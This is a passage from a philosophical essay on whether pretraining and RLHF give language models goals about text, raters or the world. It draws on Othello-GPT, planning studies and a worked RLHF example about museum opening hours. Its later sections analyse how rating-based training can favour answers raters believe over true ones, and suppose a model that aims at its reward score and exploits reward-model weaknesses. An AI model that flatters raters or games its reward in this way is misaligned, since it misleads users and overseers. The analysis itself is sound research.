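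Suppose pretraining continues after the move, and writers who haven't heard the news still write "Warsaw" in new text. The network gives the same probabilities as before and the recorded token is the same, so the gradients are still −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. Every weight changes exactly as it would have if the capital hadn't moved. Suppose instead that the capital stays in Warsaw but a hoax convinces everyone to write "Kraków". The gradient on "Warsaw" becomes +0.7 and the gradient on "Kraków" becomes −0.8, so training pushes the network towards a false answer. By the counterfactual test, training selected for agreement with the text. There was selection of true answers only because most writers knew what the capital was.

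Something in the network may still be about Poland. A fact can matter to selection through its effects, and the real location of the capital is the main reason "Warsaw" appears in the text. A frog's meals also affected its descendants only through nourishment, but Millikan still says the frog's signal is about food.

A goal's target has to be something the goal helps to bring about, as a craving for figs led to eating figs. Predicting "Warsaw" during pretraining never helped to make Warsaw the capital of Poland. Such predictions had no effect on Poland or on anything else the text describes, so pretraining can't have favoured a goal because of effects like these.

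### Predictions that change nothing

The network's predictions don't affect the text either, since every word is already in place. Suppose the network gives "Kraków" a probability of 0.9 where the text has "Warsaw". The training procedure computes the loss and moves to the next position, where the network still has to continue "The capital of Poland is Warsaw".

The text used in pretraining is already written, which is a problem for the idea that pretraining gives a network goals about text. A natural candidate for such a goal is that the passage continues as its writer would have continued it, but the passage continues that way whatever the network does. A directive state, such as a goal, is supposed to make things match it. In pretraining, the network's output has to match the text, as a description has to match what it describes.

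Similarly, paying a weather forecaster for accuracy gives her a reason to forecast rain when rain is coming, but no reason to try to make it rain. She may still want to be accurate, and that might lead her to check the barometer again before she publishes. A network could have a comparable state, such as one that brings in more of the earlier text when the next token is hard to predict. If pretraining gave that state a target, the target would be a match between the network's output and the recorded token. This is a goal about text, but a very thin one, because it isn't a goal that any text be written.

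A network that made equally good predictions without any state of this kind would have an equally low loss. So I think next-token loss gives us good reason to expect accurate descriptions of text, but only weak reason to expect goals about text.

A network's internal states do, however, affect its later predictions in a passage, even though its outputs don't. Transformers, the usual design for language models, can read states they computed at earlier positions, so gradient descent also adjusts the weights behind an early state according to how much that state helped with later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) studied this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by training models with that part of the gradient removed. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence that normal training makes a network compute things it doesn't need yet. On ordinary language, their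 results mostly suggested that whatever helps with the current token also helps with later ones, although preparation for later tokens increased with model size. So next-token loss can favour preparing for later tokens, but those tokens are part of a text that somebody has already written.

When someone uses the model to write, software picks each token according to the network's probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network continues from there. A state that in pretraining described how a passage would go now helps to make it go that way. For example, a network predicts a salesman's emails better if it represents what the salesman wants. In pretraining, this representation describes someone else's desire. When the network writes an email, the same representation steers the writing much as a desire would. On a strict selected-effects view, though, steering isn't the representation's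 function, because pretraining never selected it for steering.

### Representing the world in order to predict text

Even if pretraining gives a network only descriptions, they might still be descriptions of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a network to represent the world or the truth, but they argue that representing the world could be an efficient means of predicting text. Some internal grasp of physics, for instance, would help a network predict the words of a physics textbook. In teleosemantic terms, they say, training on prediction would then select for the ability to track features of the external world.

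The form of this argument is sound. Pumping blood is the heart's function even though it is only a means to survival. Likewise, if networks predict text by tracking physical facts, then tracking those facts may be a function of some of their parts. But the argument doesn't establish that networks predict text this way. They might instead learn which phrases go together, which can be enough for a student to do well in a physics exam.

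In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining puts strong selection pressure on networks to represent the world. Their reasoning is that there are far more ways of describing situations than there are situations to describe, so a network needs many fewer parameters to represent the underlying causes of the text and work out the words from those than to memorise sequences of words. They are more confident about fine-tuning, and describe their argument about pretraining as the more controversial of the two.

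Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 ways of mentioning a capital. Memorising every combination would require storing 200,000 sentences. A network that stored the capitals and the phrasings separately would need only 1,200 items, and it could also handle combinations absent from its training data.

Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with Grégoire Delétang and colleagues' result about compression. An ideal code uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the network gave probability *p*, so "Warsaw" at 0.7 takes about half a bit and "Kraków" at 0.2 takes about 2.3 bits. Reducing the next-token loss is therefore mathematically equivalent to finding a shorter code for the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière then claim that when a structured part of the world has produced the text, the shortest code follows that part's causal structure.

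The argument depends mostly on this claim, and the Polish example shows why it is hard to assess. A table that pairs each country with its capital city is compact, but a table that pairs their names, such as the word "Poland" with the word "Warsaw", has exactly the same number of entries. Efficiency explains why a network would avoid memorising whole sentences, but not which of these tables it has learned.

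Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to a model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Some research suggests that the network does this by carrying out a kind of optimisation as it reads. They reason that if the examples concern the world, the objective the network adopts may too. They cite an experiment in which a model learned from examples to match colour words like "cyan" to numerical colour codes. This part of their case comes closest to goals, because it is about objectives. But a colour code in a prompt is also text, and the network could succeed by continuing the pattern of the examples. In their later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say that prediction alone is most likely to be enough in formally constrained domains, such as board games.

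### Othello-GPT and other hidden processes

The standard example is a small network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flipping some of their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. There are far too many possible games for a network to memorise, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, but Othello-GPT still put most of its probability on legal moves. It did equally well on games with an opening move that the team had left out of the training data.

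Li's team looked for a representation of the board inside the network using *probes*, small separate classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use what the probe finds. The network's activity might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activity so that the probe would read a different board. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal sequence of moves could have led to it. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler version of the encoding, which marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Changing a disc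 from "yours" to "mine" again changed the predicted moves as the rules require.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, these states arose because they helped the network predict moves, so their function is to carry information about the board. The experiments show that next-token loss can produce an accurate internal model of something nobody described to the network, and that the network relies on this model, but I don't think they show that the model is about anything other than text. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so we can't hold the moves fixed and change the board the way we held the text fixed and moved the capital. "There is a white disc on D3" and "these moves lead, under the rules, to white on D3" are true in exactly the same cases. Goldstein and Levinstein have a related worry that the rules of Othello are in effect a grammar that allows some moves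 and forbids others.

It is also unclear how orderly the network's model of the game is. Goldstein and Levinstein report work suggesting that Othello-GPT computes moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

Other researchers have trained networks on sequences generated by hidden processes they designed, so they can compare the network's internal states with the correct answer. Adam Shai and colleagues, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein describe, found that the internal activity of transformers had the geometry that theory predicts for an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden process. This is good evidence that a network can represent a cause when its training data contain only the effects, at least when the process is simple.

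*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. The team trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did well. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces acting on the planets, to see whether it had learned something like Newton's law of gravitation. The forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them varied from one sample of solar systems to another. The team concluded that the network had probably learned rules of thumb for particular tasks. It may still have represented where the planets were. But good predictions don't guarantee that a network has recovered the process behind its data, even when that process is simple and knowing it would be very useful.

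### The reply from word statistics

For models trained on ordinary language, the apparent evidence that they represent the world has a rival explanation. Williams discusses a study in which a model's internal states for colour words were arranged like the colours themselves, so that words for similar colours produced similar states. He points out that people also use the words for similar colours in similar ways. The model might be relying on a match between its states and the statistics of colour words. Its states would then match the colours only as a side effect, because the statistics mirror the colours.

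In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) defends a general version of this reply, which she calls the Statistical Hypothesis. On her view, language models succeed because the placement of words correlates strongly with their meaning. The models reflect the meaning present in the text as a whole, but they don't function to represent it. She proposes testing for semantic understanding by asking whether the meanings of a system's states best explain its internal workings. The system fails if the probability that certain words occur together explains them equally well.

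Titus asks about understanding, which content doesn't require. Her contrast between meaning and statistics is still relevant, because a state can't have the function of tracking the capital of Poland if it helps the network only by tracking the word "Warsaw". In reply to similar research, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model may keep track of the world through its sensitivity to word statistics. The two explanations would then be compatible, just as a frog can detect food by detecting small dark moving things.

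The comparison with the frog helps them less than it seems to. The frog's response to small dark things persisted because it was a way of getting food. In pretraining, the means and end are reversed, since any tracking of the capital persisted because it was a way of predicting words. Neander's theory doesn't help them either. She says that the frog's signal is about the small, dark, moving thing its visual system responds to, not about food. A network in pretraining receives only text, so on her approach its states would presumably be about features of the text. Millikan's theory is more flexible. She looks at the conditions that explain past success, and part of the usual explanation of why "Warsaw" was a good prediction is that writers knew Warsaw was the capital. She could include that fact in the content, but she could also limit the content to the word.

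We can at least find out which correspondence a network relies on. Williams requires that the network's processing be sensitive to the relations between its internal states, and that its success depend on how well those relations match what they supposedly represent. As evidence of sensitivity, he cites work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who took the change inside a network that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and applied it to other countries. It tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. But a relation between country words and capital words would explain the successes just as well as a relation between countries and capitals.

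To test whether a model's success depends on how well a layer fits the facts or how well it fits word statistics, Williams proposes an experiment on cases where the two disagree. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the layer to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the word statistics more closely instead, and see which change improves performance more. For a purely pretrained model, performance would have to mean predicting the most likely tokens, since this is what training rewarded.

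The closest study to this experiment that Williams found is a 2023 paper by Yida Chen and colleagues. They located what seemed to be latitude and longitude in two pretrained models and pushed the internal states for cities away from their correct positions. The models then named the wrong country for a city much more often. Pushing the states towards the correct positions helped only slightly. Williams has reservations because the team scored the answers against the facts, not against what people are likely to write, and never tried the corresponding intervention on word statistics. The result shows that these states affect the models' answers, but it doesn't show that they do so because they match the map.

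Williams also describes how a pretrained model could use real facts to predict false text. If the text so far suggests a writer who is bad at geography, the model might start with the correct capital and adjust its answer away from it. This seems plausible to me for capable models, because mistakes usually resemble the truth in some way, and a model that represents the truth could use that resemblance.

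### Concepts about the world and goals about text

A crossword solver reads the clue "Long-eared burrower (6)", remembers that rabbits have long ears and dig burrows, and writes RABBIT in the grid. She is thinking about rabbits, but she wants to put the right word in six squares, which doesn't require a rabbit to exist anywhere.

A language model's concepts may likewise be about the world, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue, while any target it got from pretraining concerns text. Most of the published debate is about the concepts. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about them, it doesn't follow that next-token loss selects for world-directed goals. But if Titus is right, such goals are less likely, because a model would have no concepts about the world to build them from.

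A goal is partly about whatever its concepts are about. The desire to bury an iPhone under a magnolia is partly about magnolias because it contains the concept of a magnolia. But the concepts alone don't determine what would satisfy a desire, which also depends on how the desire uses them. Someone who wants to write a novel about a murder has a desire that involves the concept of murder, but a murder wouldn't satisfy it. Similarly, if an internal state leads a model to produce the *word* for something, the state is partly about that thing, but its target is still the word.

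A pretrained model that has concepts of Poland and of capital cities has the concepts it would need for a goal about Poland's capital. To have that goal, it would also need a state that uses those concepts to specify an outcome and directs the model's behaviour towards it. Next-token loss never rewarded a state for changing anything in Poland.

### Is the planned rabbit a word or an animal?

An experiment on poetry found a state inside a language model that looks like a goal and contains a concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model finished the couplet with a line comparing the person's hunger to a starving rabbit's.

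The researchers wanted to know when the model had selected "rabbit". They broke its activity down into *features*, which are patterns that tend to go with a recognisable word or idea. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green", even though this doesn't rhyme. The state meets several of the conditions for a goal, because it came before the line, affected how the line ended, and led to different wording before the ending depending on the planned word.

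Some evidence suggests that the plan is about a word. "Rabbit" and "habit" are related only by sound, and "bunny" would name the same animal but break the rhyme. Other evidence suggests that the plan also involves the animal. The carrot in the first line makes a rabbit a sensible thing to mention, and the second line is about hunger, which rabbits feel. The same paper reports that the model uses some of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. If its "rabbit" feature is also active for the French word *lapin*, then the feature represents more than an English spelling.

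The case is easier to judge if we separate the concept from the target. The concept may well be of the animal, although the word statistics reply applies here too. The target is for the line to end with the word "rabbit", and an actual rabbit would not help achieve that. The model is like the crossword solver, except that it also needs a rhyme.

Our distinction between the word and the animal may also not fit the model well. In their summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may not line up with human concepts, because its training was so unlike our own learning. A state that combined how a word sounds, which words accompany it and what rabbits are like would be useful if it helped to predict text, and pretraining never rewarded the network for keeping these apart. But even if the content were mixed in this way, the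 target would still be in the text, because only the word can end the line.

We also need more evidence before we can attribute this plan to next-token loss. Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku to be a useful assistant, and people who ask an assistant for a couplet expect it to rhyme. On a selected-effects view, fine-tuning could matter even if it left the relevant weights unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that has only had pretraining but, by coincidence, has the same weights as a fine-tuned one. They hold that the states which owe their content to fine-tuning in the fine-tuned network would lack that content in the pretrained one. Finding the same "rabbit" state in a purely pretrained model would show that pretraining can produce it, but the two states might still have different functions.

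In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in two versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, one with pretraining only and one also trained to follow instructions. They counted something as planning only if the model represented a later token in advance and that representation influenced the tokens in between. On the rhyming task, Gemma didn't plan as Haiku had, but chose each word as it reached it. On short programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. The instruction training refined planning that was already present in the pretrained version.

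So next-token loss can produce states that pick out a later token and shape the text leading up to it, at least in code. During pretraining, such a state could lower the loss only by helping to predict a token already in the recorded text. Gemma-2-2B is much less capable than the best current models, and it may fail to plan rhymes because it is too small. To find out whether pretraining alone can produce a plan like Haiku's, researchers would have to repeat the rhyming experiment on a large model that has not been fine-tuned.

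## What does reward from human ratings select for?

In pretraining, a network's outputs have no effect on the text it learns from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes the responses, and their scores determine how its weights change. An internal state that influences those responses can therefore help cause the result that preserves it, much as a craving for figs was preserved because it led to eating figs. This means RLHF can select for goals in a way that next-token loss can't. But a response has several results, and we need to know which of them such a goal would be about.

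### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose people often ask a model whether their town's museum opens on Mondays. It used to, but it stopped last year. The model sometimes correctly answers "closed" and sometimes incorrectly answers "open". Developers show both answers to raters, who each pick the one they prefer. Most of the raters remember visiting on a Monday and haven't heard about the change, so they pick "open".

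The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which assigns a number *r*(*a*) to each answer *a*. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]))

If the rewards are equal, a rater is equally likely to pick either option. The chance of picking the option with the higher reward is 0.73 if the rewards differ by 1, and 0.88 if they differ by 2. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every reward would not change these chances. If 73% of raters pick "open" over "closed", the reward model can fit their choices by giving "open" a reward of 2 and "closed" a reward of 1.

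The reward model's penalty is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty and its gradient have the same form as in next-token prediction. If the two answers start with equal rewards and a rater picks "open", the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on the reward for "open" and +0.5 on the reward for "closed", so training raises the first reward and lowers the second. A rater who picks "closed" causes the opposite changes. If 73% of raters pick the same answer, the updates balance when its reward is 1 higher than the other's. The museum's opening hours affect this calculation only if they affect what the raters choose.

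### Maximising reward without moving far

The developers now adjust the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty keeps the responses fluent, and it keeps them similar to the ones that the reward model learned from. If *p*₀(*a*) is the starting probability of an answer and *p*(*a*) is its new probability, training tries to maximise

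*J* = Σ *p*(*a*) *r*(*a*) − β Σ *p*(*a*) log[*p*(*a*) / *p*₀(*a*)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the divergence from the starting model, which is zero if nothing has changed, and the number β sets how much divergence costs. The best possible probabilities are

*p*\*(*a*) = *p*₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for *r*(*a*) and substitute the result into *J*. That gives *J* = β log *Z* − β Σ *p*(*a*) log[*p*(*a*) / *p*\*(*a*)]. The last sum is the divergence from *p*\*, which is never negative, so *J* is highest when the sum is zero and *p* equals *p*\*.

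Suppose the starting model says "closed" with probability 0.8 and "open" with probability 0.2, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Start | Reward | Start × exp(reward/β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (true) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 × 7.39 = 5.91 | 0.35 |
| Open (false) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 × 54.60 = 10.92 | 0.65 |

The model was right four times in five before this training, and it is now wrong about two times in three. The divergence penalty keeps it from always answering "open". Always answering "open" would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.8, for a *J* of about 1.2, which is about what the unchanged model would get. The mixture in the table gives 1.41.

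The result depends heavily on β. With a β of 2, "open" would rise only to 0.29, and with a β of 0.2 it would reach 0.97. In practice there are too many possible responses to calculate the optimum, so the procedure samples some responses and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The average reward at the start is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If we could adjust the two answers' scores directly, as we did for "Warsaw" and "Kraków", the gradient of *J* would be 0.2 × (2 − 1.2) = +0.16 for "open" and 0.8 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.16 for "closed".

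### Reopening the museum

To apply the counterfactual test, suppose the museum starts opening on Mondays again but the raters' beliefs don't change. They make the same choices, so the reward model learns the same rewards and the language model receives the same updates. "Open" still rises to 0.65, although it is now the true answer, so truth makes no difference to the update when the ratings are held fixed.

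Suppose instead that the museum is still closed on Mondays, but the raters find out. If the two rewards are swapped, "closed" rises from 0.8 to 0.97. The facts are the same, so the change in the raters' beliefs has reversed the direction of training.

Holding the ratings fixed shows that truth can affect the weights only through the ratings. That doesn't settle the matter in favour of the raters' beliefs, because an indirect influence can still be part of the explanation. Flies affected a frog's descendants only through nourishment, and they still help to explain why frogs catch them. Whether truth does affect the weights this way depends on whether the ratings would have been different if the facts had been different.

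### Truth and helpfulness

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that training on human preferences selects for tracking the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that already follows instructions reasonably well. Judges rank pairs of responses solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and developers train the model on the rankings. Internal states that carry information about the facts help the model produce higher-ranked responses, so training reinforces them for carrying that information. The states thereby acquire the function of tracking the facts, and can keep it even if the model sometimes gets things wrong.

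The argument also applies to other standards that raters use. Helpful instructions for mending a tap have to work on the tap, and a harmless answer must not lead to harm. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that meeting these standards depends on the world too, though they consider factual accuracy the clearest case. They limit the claim about accuracy to domains where training emphasised it. In a 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they still call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one.

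People can rank answers only by what they believe is true, even if they sincerely try to reward accuracy, as the museum's raters might. The imaginary judges would select purely for truth only if they never made mistakes. Ratings of helpfulness have a similar problem, because raters usually choose between two sets of instructions, such as those for fixing a dripping tap, before anyone has tried them.

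A further difficulty is that some training on human ratings may not select for goals. The example uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Solving the formula for *p*\* for the reward gives *r*(*a*) = β log[*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)] + β log *Z*. The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Developers can therefore put β log[*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)] in place of the reward in the logistic formula and train the language model directly on the raters' choices. But in its usual form, DPO uses responses that raters have already ranked. As in pretraining, nothing the network outputs during this training affects what anyone thinks of it. DPO may well favour states that describe what makes a response good, but whether it favours states for bringing about good responses is less clear. The case for goals is stronger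 when the model writes new responses during training and the procedure scores those.

Jumbly Grindrod raises a different objection in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. He finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model represents things, since fine-tuning isn't why today's models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content has nothing to do with how impressive the system is. Very simple animals have states with content, so a small amount of training could add a function that a large amount of earlier training did not. This seems right. Grindrod's premise has also become weaker, since Coelho Mollo and Millière report that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

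Williams also thinks that RLHF can give a model the task of answering truthfully, and he supports this by comparing models to frogs. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the snapping was stabilised by the nourishment in such things. He argues that a model's disposition to give an answer is likewise stabilised by the answer's appropriateness.

But the comparison can also be used against Williams. A pellet gives a frog no nourishment, however much it looks like a fly, whereas a false answer that the raters believe earns just as much reward as a true one. In the museum example, the raters' belief corresponds to nourishment, and truth is more like being small and black, a property that usually accompanies what matters. Williams could reply that blackness doesn't make a fly nutritious, whereas an answer's truth is often part of why a well-informed rater believes it. So truth does more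 than accompany belief, at least when the rater is well informed.

This reply gets most support from Millikan's rule, which identifies the conditions that explain past successes in the historically usual way. If raters usually believe true answers because they know the facts, then the usual explanation of a high rating includes the facts. But the rule doesn't require us to trace the explanation back that far. We could stop at the raters' belief in the answer, which was present in all the successes, including those that truth doesn't explain.

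### Raters who are usually right

How much does it help if raters are usually right? The formulas give a more precise answer than we might expect. In the logistic model, the odds that a rater prefers *a* to *b* equal exp(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)). Combining this with the formula for *p*\* gives

new odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

With β at 0.5, training multiplies the model's odds of giving an answer by the square of the raters' preference odds. Suppose nine raters in ten know that the museum is closed on Mondays and prefer that answer. Their preference odds are 9 to 1, so training multiplies the odds of "closed" by 81, and its probability rises from 0.8 to over 0.99. The trained model rarely repeats the tenth rater's mistake. If nine raters in ten instead hold the outdated belief that the museum is open, training multiplies the odds of "open" by 81, and the probability of this false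 answer rises from 0.2 to 0.95.

So scattered mistakes do little damage, but shared ones can win. What rises is the answer that most raters prefer on that question, and it doesn't help that the same raters are right about a hundred other things. (A real reward model makes this less tidy, because it learns from many questions at once and might pick up, say, that answers citing a recent date tend to be better.)

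A model could be disposed to give true answers or to give the answers that most raters think are true. Both dispositions earn the same reward where most raters are right, but the second earns more where most are wrong. Ratings of this kind can therefore never favour telling the truth over saying what raters believe.

As Neander points out, selection can favour only responses that a system is able to make. A model that couldn't predict its raters' mistakes couldn't exploit them, so it would earn the most reward by giving its own best answer. But language models can predict common mistakes, because pretraining taught them to predict what people write, including when people are wrong.

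How raters come to be right also matters. Suppose a breeder wants dogs that can find truffles, and breeds only those that lead her to a spot where she digs one up. Her judgement decides which dogs breed, but truffles are clearly part of the explanation, because a dog that scratches at bare earth isn't chosen. If she never digs and just keeps the dogs that scratch most eagerly, truffles are no longer part of the explanation, unless eager scratching happens to go with finding them. Raters who look up the museum's hours are like the breeder who digs, while those who go by how an answer sounds are like the breeder who judges by the scratching.

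When raters checked the facts or knew them well, their ratings would have been different if the facts had been, so we can say that training selected for true answers by way of the raters. On questions that raters couldn't check, training selected for answers that sounded right to them. A model trained on both kinds of question might have learned a different disposition for each, or a single disposition to satisfy the rater, which would have done well on both.

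### Beliefs, approval and clicks

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a conclusion close to the hypothesis we are examining. It argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the teleosemantic requirement about selection history. On its view, the internal states of a purely pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of outputs. The paper adds that a model may not need to represent the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned.

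The museum example supports the part about fine-tuning, since the updates depended on what the raters believed and not on the opening hours. Among the rules for choosing a link, Millikan's gives the best support. She takes the kimu's inner state to be about safety from predators, not the redness that triggers it. If we treat the model the same way, its state is about what earned the reward, which was convincing the rater, even though a fact about the museum might sometimes trigger it.

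However, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is about what a model's states represent, and our question is about its goals. A state that represents human beliefs might carry the information that people think the museum opens on Mondays. That state is descriptive, and a sociologist could have one too. A rater-directed goal is for a rater to *come* to have some attitude to the model's answer. Information about people's existing beliefs would help a model achieve this goal, but it would be equally useful to a model whose goal was to correct those beliefs.

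Even for a directive state, "what the rater thinks" covers several different targets. A rater may believe that an answer is true, may approve of it, and may choose it. These usually go together, but they can come apart:

| Case | Believes the answer is true | Approves of it | Chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outdated answer about the museum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A correct diagnosis put rudely | Yes | No | No |
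| Accurate advice that the developers' guidelines forbid | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dull but correct answer, clicked by mistake | Yes | No | Yes |

The reward follows the last column in every row. By the counterfactual test, truth matters only because it usually leads to belief, and belief and approval matter only because they usually lead to the choice. If a goal's target were the last human step in this sequence, the target would be the rater's click.

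But Papineau's rule, applied strictly, implies that the goal is about the response itself, not the rater's belief or click. He asks which failures would be the desire's own fault. If a rater is convinced by an answer but clicks the wrong button, the fault is the rater's, so the click isn't the effect *peculiar* to the goal. A rater who misreads a clear answer is also at fault, so the rater's belief isn't the peculiar effect either. That leaves only the response, perhaps described as one that would convince an ordinary reader.

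The difference between these targets would matter once the model was in use. An ordinary conversation may have no rating, so a model aiming at clicks would have nothing to aim for unless it asked for a thumbs-up. A model aiming at approval could try to please the user, and one aiming at belief could try to convince the user even if that made the user dislike it.

Strictly speaking, all three have a problem, because during most updates the reward model scores a response that nobody reads, using patterns it learned from ratings of *earlier* responses. The raters' beliefs are among the causes of the score, but the response has no effect on them, much as the network's predictions in pretraining had no effect on the location of Poland's capital. A selected-effects theorist who wants the target to be a rater's belief has to point to occasions when a response produced that belief. Such occasions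 exist, because developers may collect new ratings as the model improves and retrain the reward model on them, but they are a small part of the model's training history.

### A borrowed link to the world

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a form of selection and that raters care about the facts, but denies that this gives a model's states their own connection to the world. The frog's ancestors starved if they failed to catch flies. The world that selected them was also the world their states were about, and they interacted with it through their own bodies. In RLHF, training selects the model, but the rater is the one in contact with the world. Cojocariu describes a rater who reads a piece of text and compares it with her own beliefs. The model receives only a single number, which makes similar text more or less likely. He concludes that the model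 borrows its link to the world from the raters.

He illustrates the point with a group of settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon stop associating the word "outside" with open air, because Mars has almost no air. The model, trained on text from Earth, keeps recommending that people step outside for fresh air. Its states depended on text about Earth, and nothing on Mars corrects them until someone writes new text and trains a model on it.

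*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related claim that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. It gives this as a reason to understand language models without appealing to representation at all.

Of the rules we have considered, Neander's is the closest to Cojocariu's position. Neander limits a perceptual state's content to what the sensory system can respond to, and Cojocariu stresses that the frog's signal depends on the fly in real time and stops when the fly is taken away. A model's answer to a question about a museum's hours doesn't depend on the museum in this way, and it stays the same if the museum changes its hours that morning.

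Many human beliefs fail this test too. Someone who moved away ten years ago and still thinks the museum opens on Mondays has a belief about the museum, though a false one. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and depend entirely on others for what they think about it. Cojocariu answers that people learned language on top of direct acquaintance with other things, such as the heat of a fire, while the model has no such base. But this answer goes beyond selection history, because it assumes that an animal must experience the world before any word can refer to it. A teleosemanticist needn't accept that, and the truffle dogs show that a trait can still be connected to the world when its reward depends on a selector's judgement.

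The Mars example also supports him less once the model is trained on ratings. If the settlers rate the model's answers, they will mark down the advice about fresh air, and training will make that advice less likely even if no one writes a new corpus. The model's link to the world depends on the raters, but changes in the world still affect the model as long as the ratings continue.

Even so, the contrast between the frog and the model bears on goals. A frog benefits from catching flies whether or not anyone is watching, but a model benefits from giving a true answer only if a rater, or a stand-in for one, approves of it. Approval therefore plays the role for the model that food plays for the frog. Cojocariu uses the contrast to deny that models have any connection to the world, but it supports at least as much the view that their goals would be directed at raters.

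### The reward score as a rival

Most updates in RLHF use a reward model's score rather than a rater's, so a high score from the reward model is the effect that a goal most regularly had during training. If this is the target, RLHF selects for high scores rather than for truth or anyone's opinion. Under our definitions, this target would count as world-directed, because a number in a computer is neither a property of text nor a state of the people who judge it. However, defenders of world-directed goals are unlikely to have this kind of target in mind.

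The reward model can score a response higher or lower than the raters would, and the exponential in the formula for *p*\* can turn a small scoring error into a large error in the response's probability. Suppose the museum model has a third possible response, a rambling page about the history of museums that never answers the question. The raters would dislike it, and it starts with a probability of 0.01 (taken from the probability of "closed"). But longer responses won most of the comparisons on other topics, so the reward model gives this one a score of 4. Its weight in the formula is 0.01 × exp(4/0.5) = 29.8, compared with 5.8 for "closed" and 10.9 for "open". After training, the model would produce the rambling page 64% of the time, even though no rater ever approved of it or was misled by it.

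The score does better on the counterfactual test than any earlier link. If we change the facts, the raters' beliefs and their approval but keep the score fixed, the update stays the same, whereas changing only the score changes the update. Dretske's rule, that a desire is for whatever outcome has the reinforcing effect, gives the same result. Here an experimenter could supply the links separately. Convincing a rater without entering a score would leave the weights unchanged, but entering a high score for a response that nobody had read would reinforce it.

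One objection is that this argument favours the score only because it comes later than the other candidates. The weight update comes later still, but saying that a goal is about its own reinforcement would be like saying that a craving for sugar is really a craving for offspring. Anyone who stops at the score needs a reason not to go on to the update, and that reason might also be a reason to stop before the score.

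A second objection comes from the limit we considered adding to Neander's rule, that a system's goal can only be about things it can detect. In ordinary RLHF, the language model never receives its score as an input. The score changes the weights after the response is finished, so the model can't check whether it scored high and try again if it didn't. But it can read its own text and adjust what comes next. Under the limit, its goal would be about some property of the response that usually received a high score, such as being clear and confident. The limit would also exclude the raters' beliefs and clicks, so human ratings would have produced a text-directed goal, contrary to the hypothesis.

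A model could still have a concept of raters or scores without detecting either, since pretraining text describes how developers train language models. A capable model might aim at a score it could only infer, much as people want things for descendants they will never meet. Training would favour that aim if thinking about the score led to higher-scoring responses than simply writing well did, which is plausible where the reward model had weaknesses that the language model could work out.

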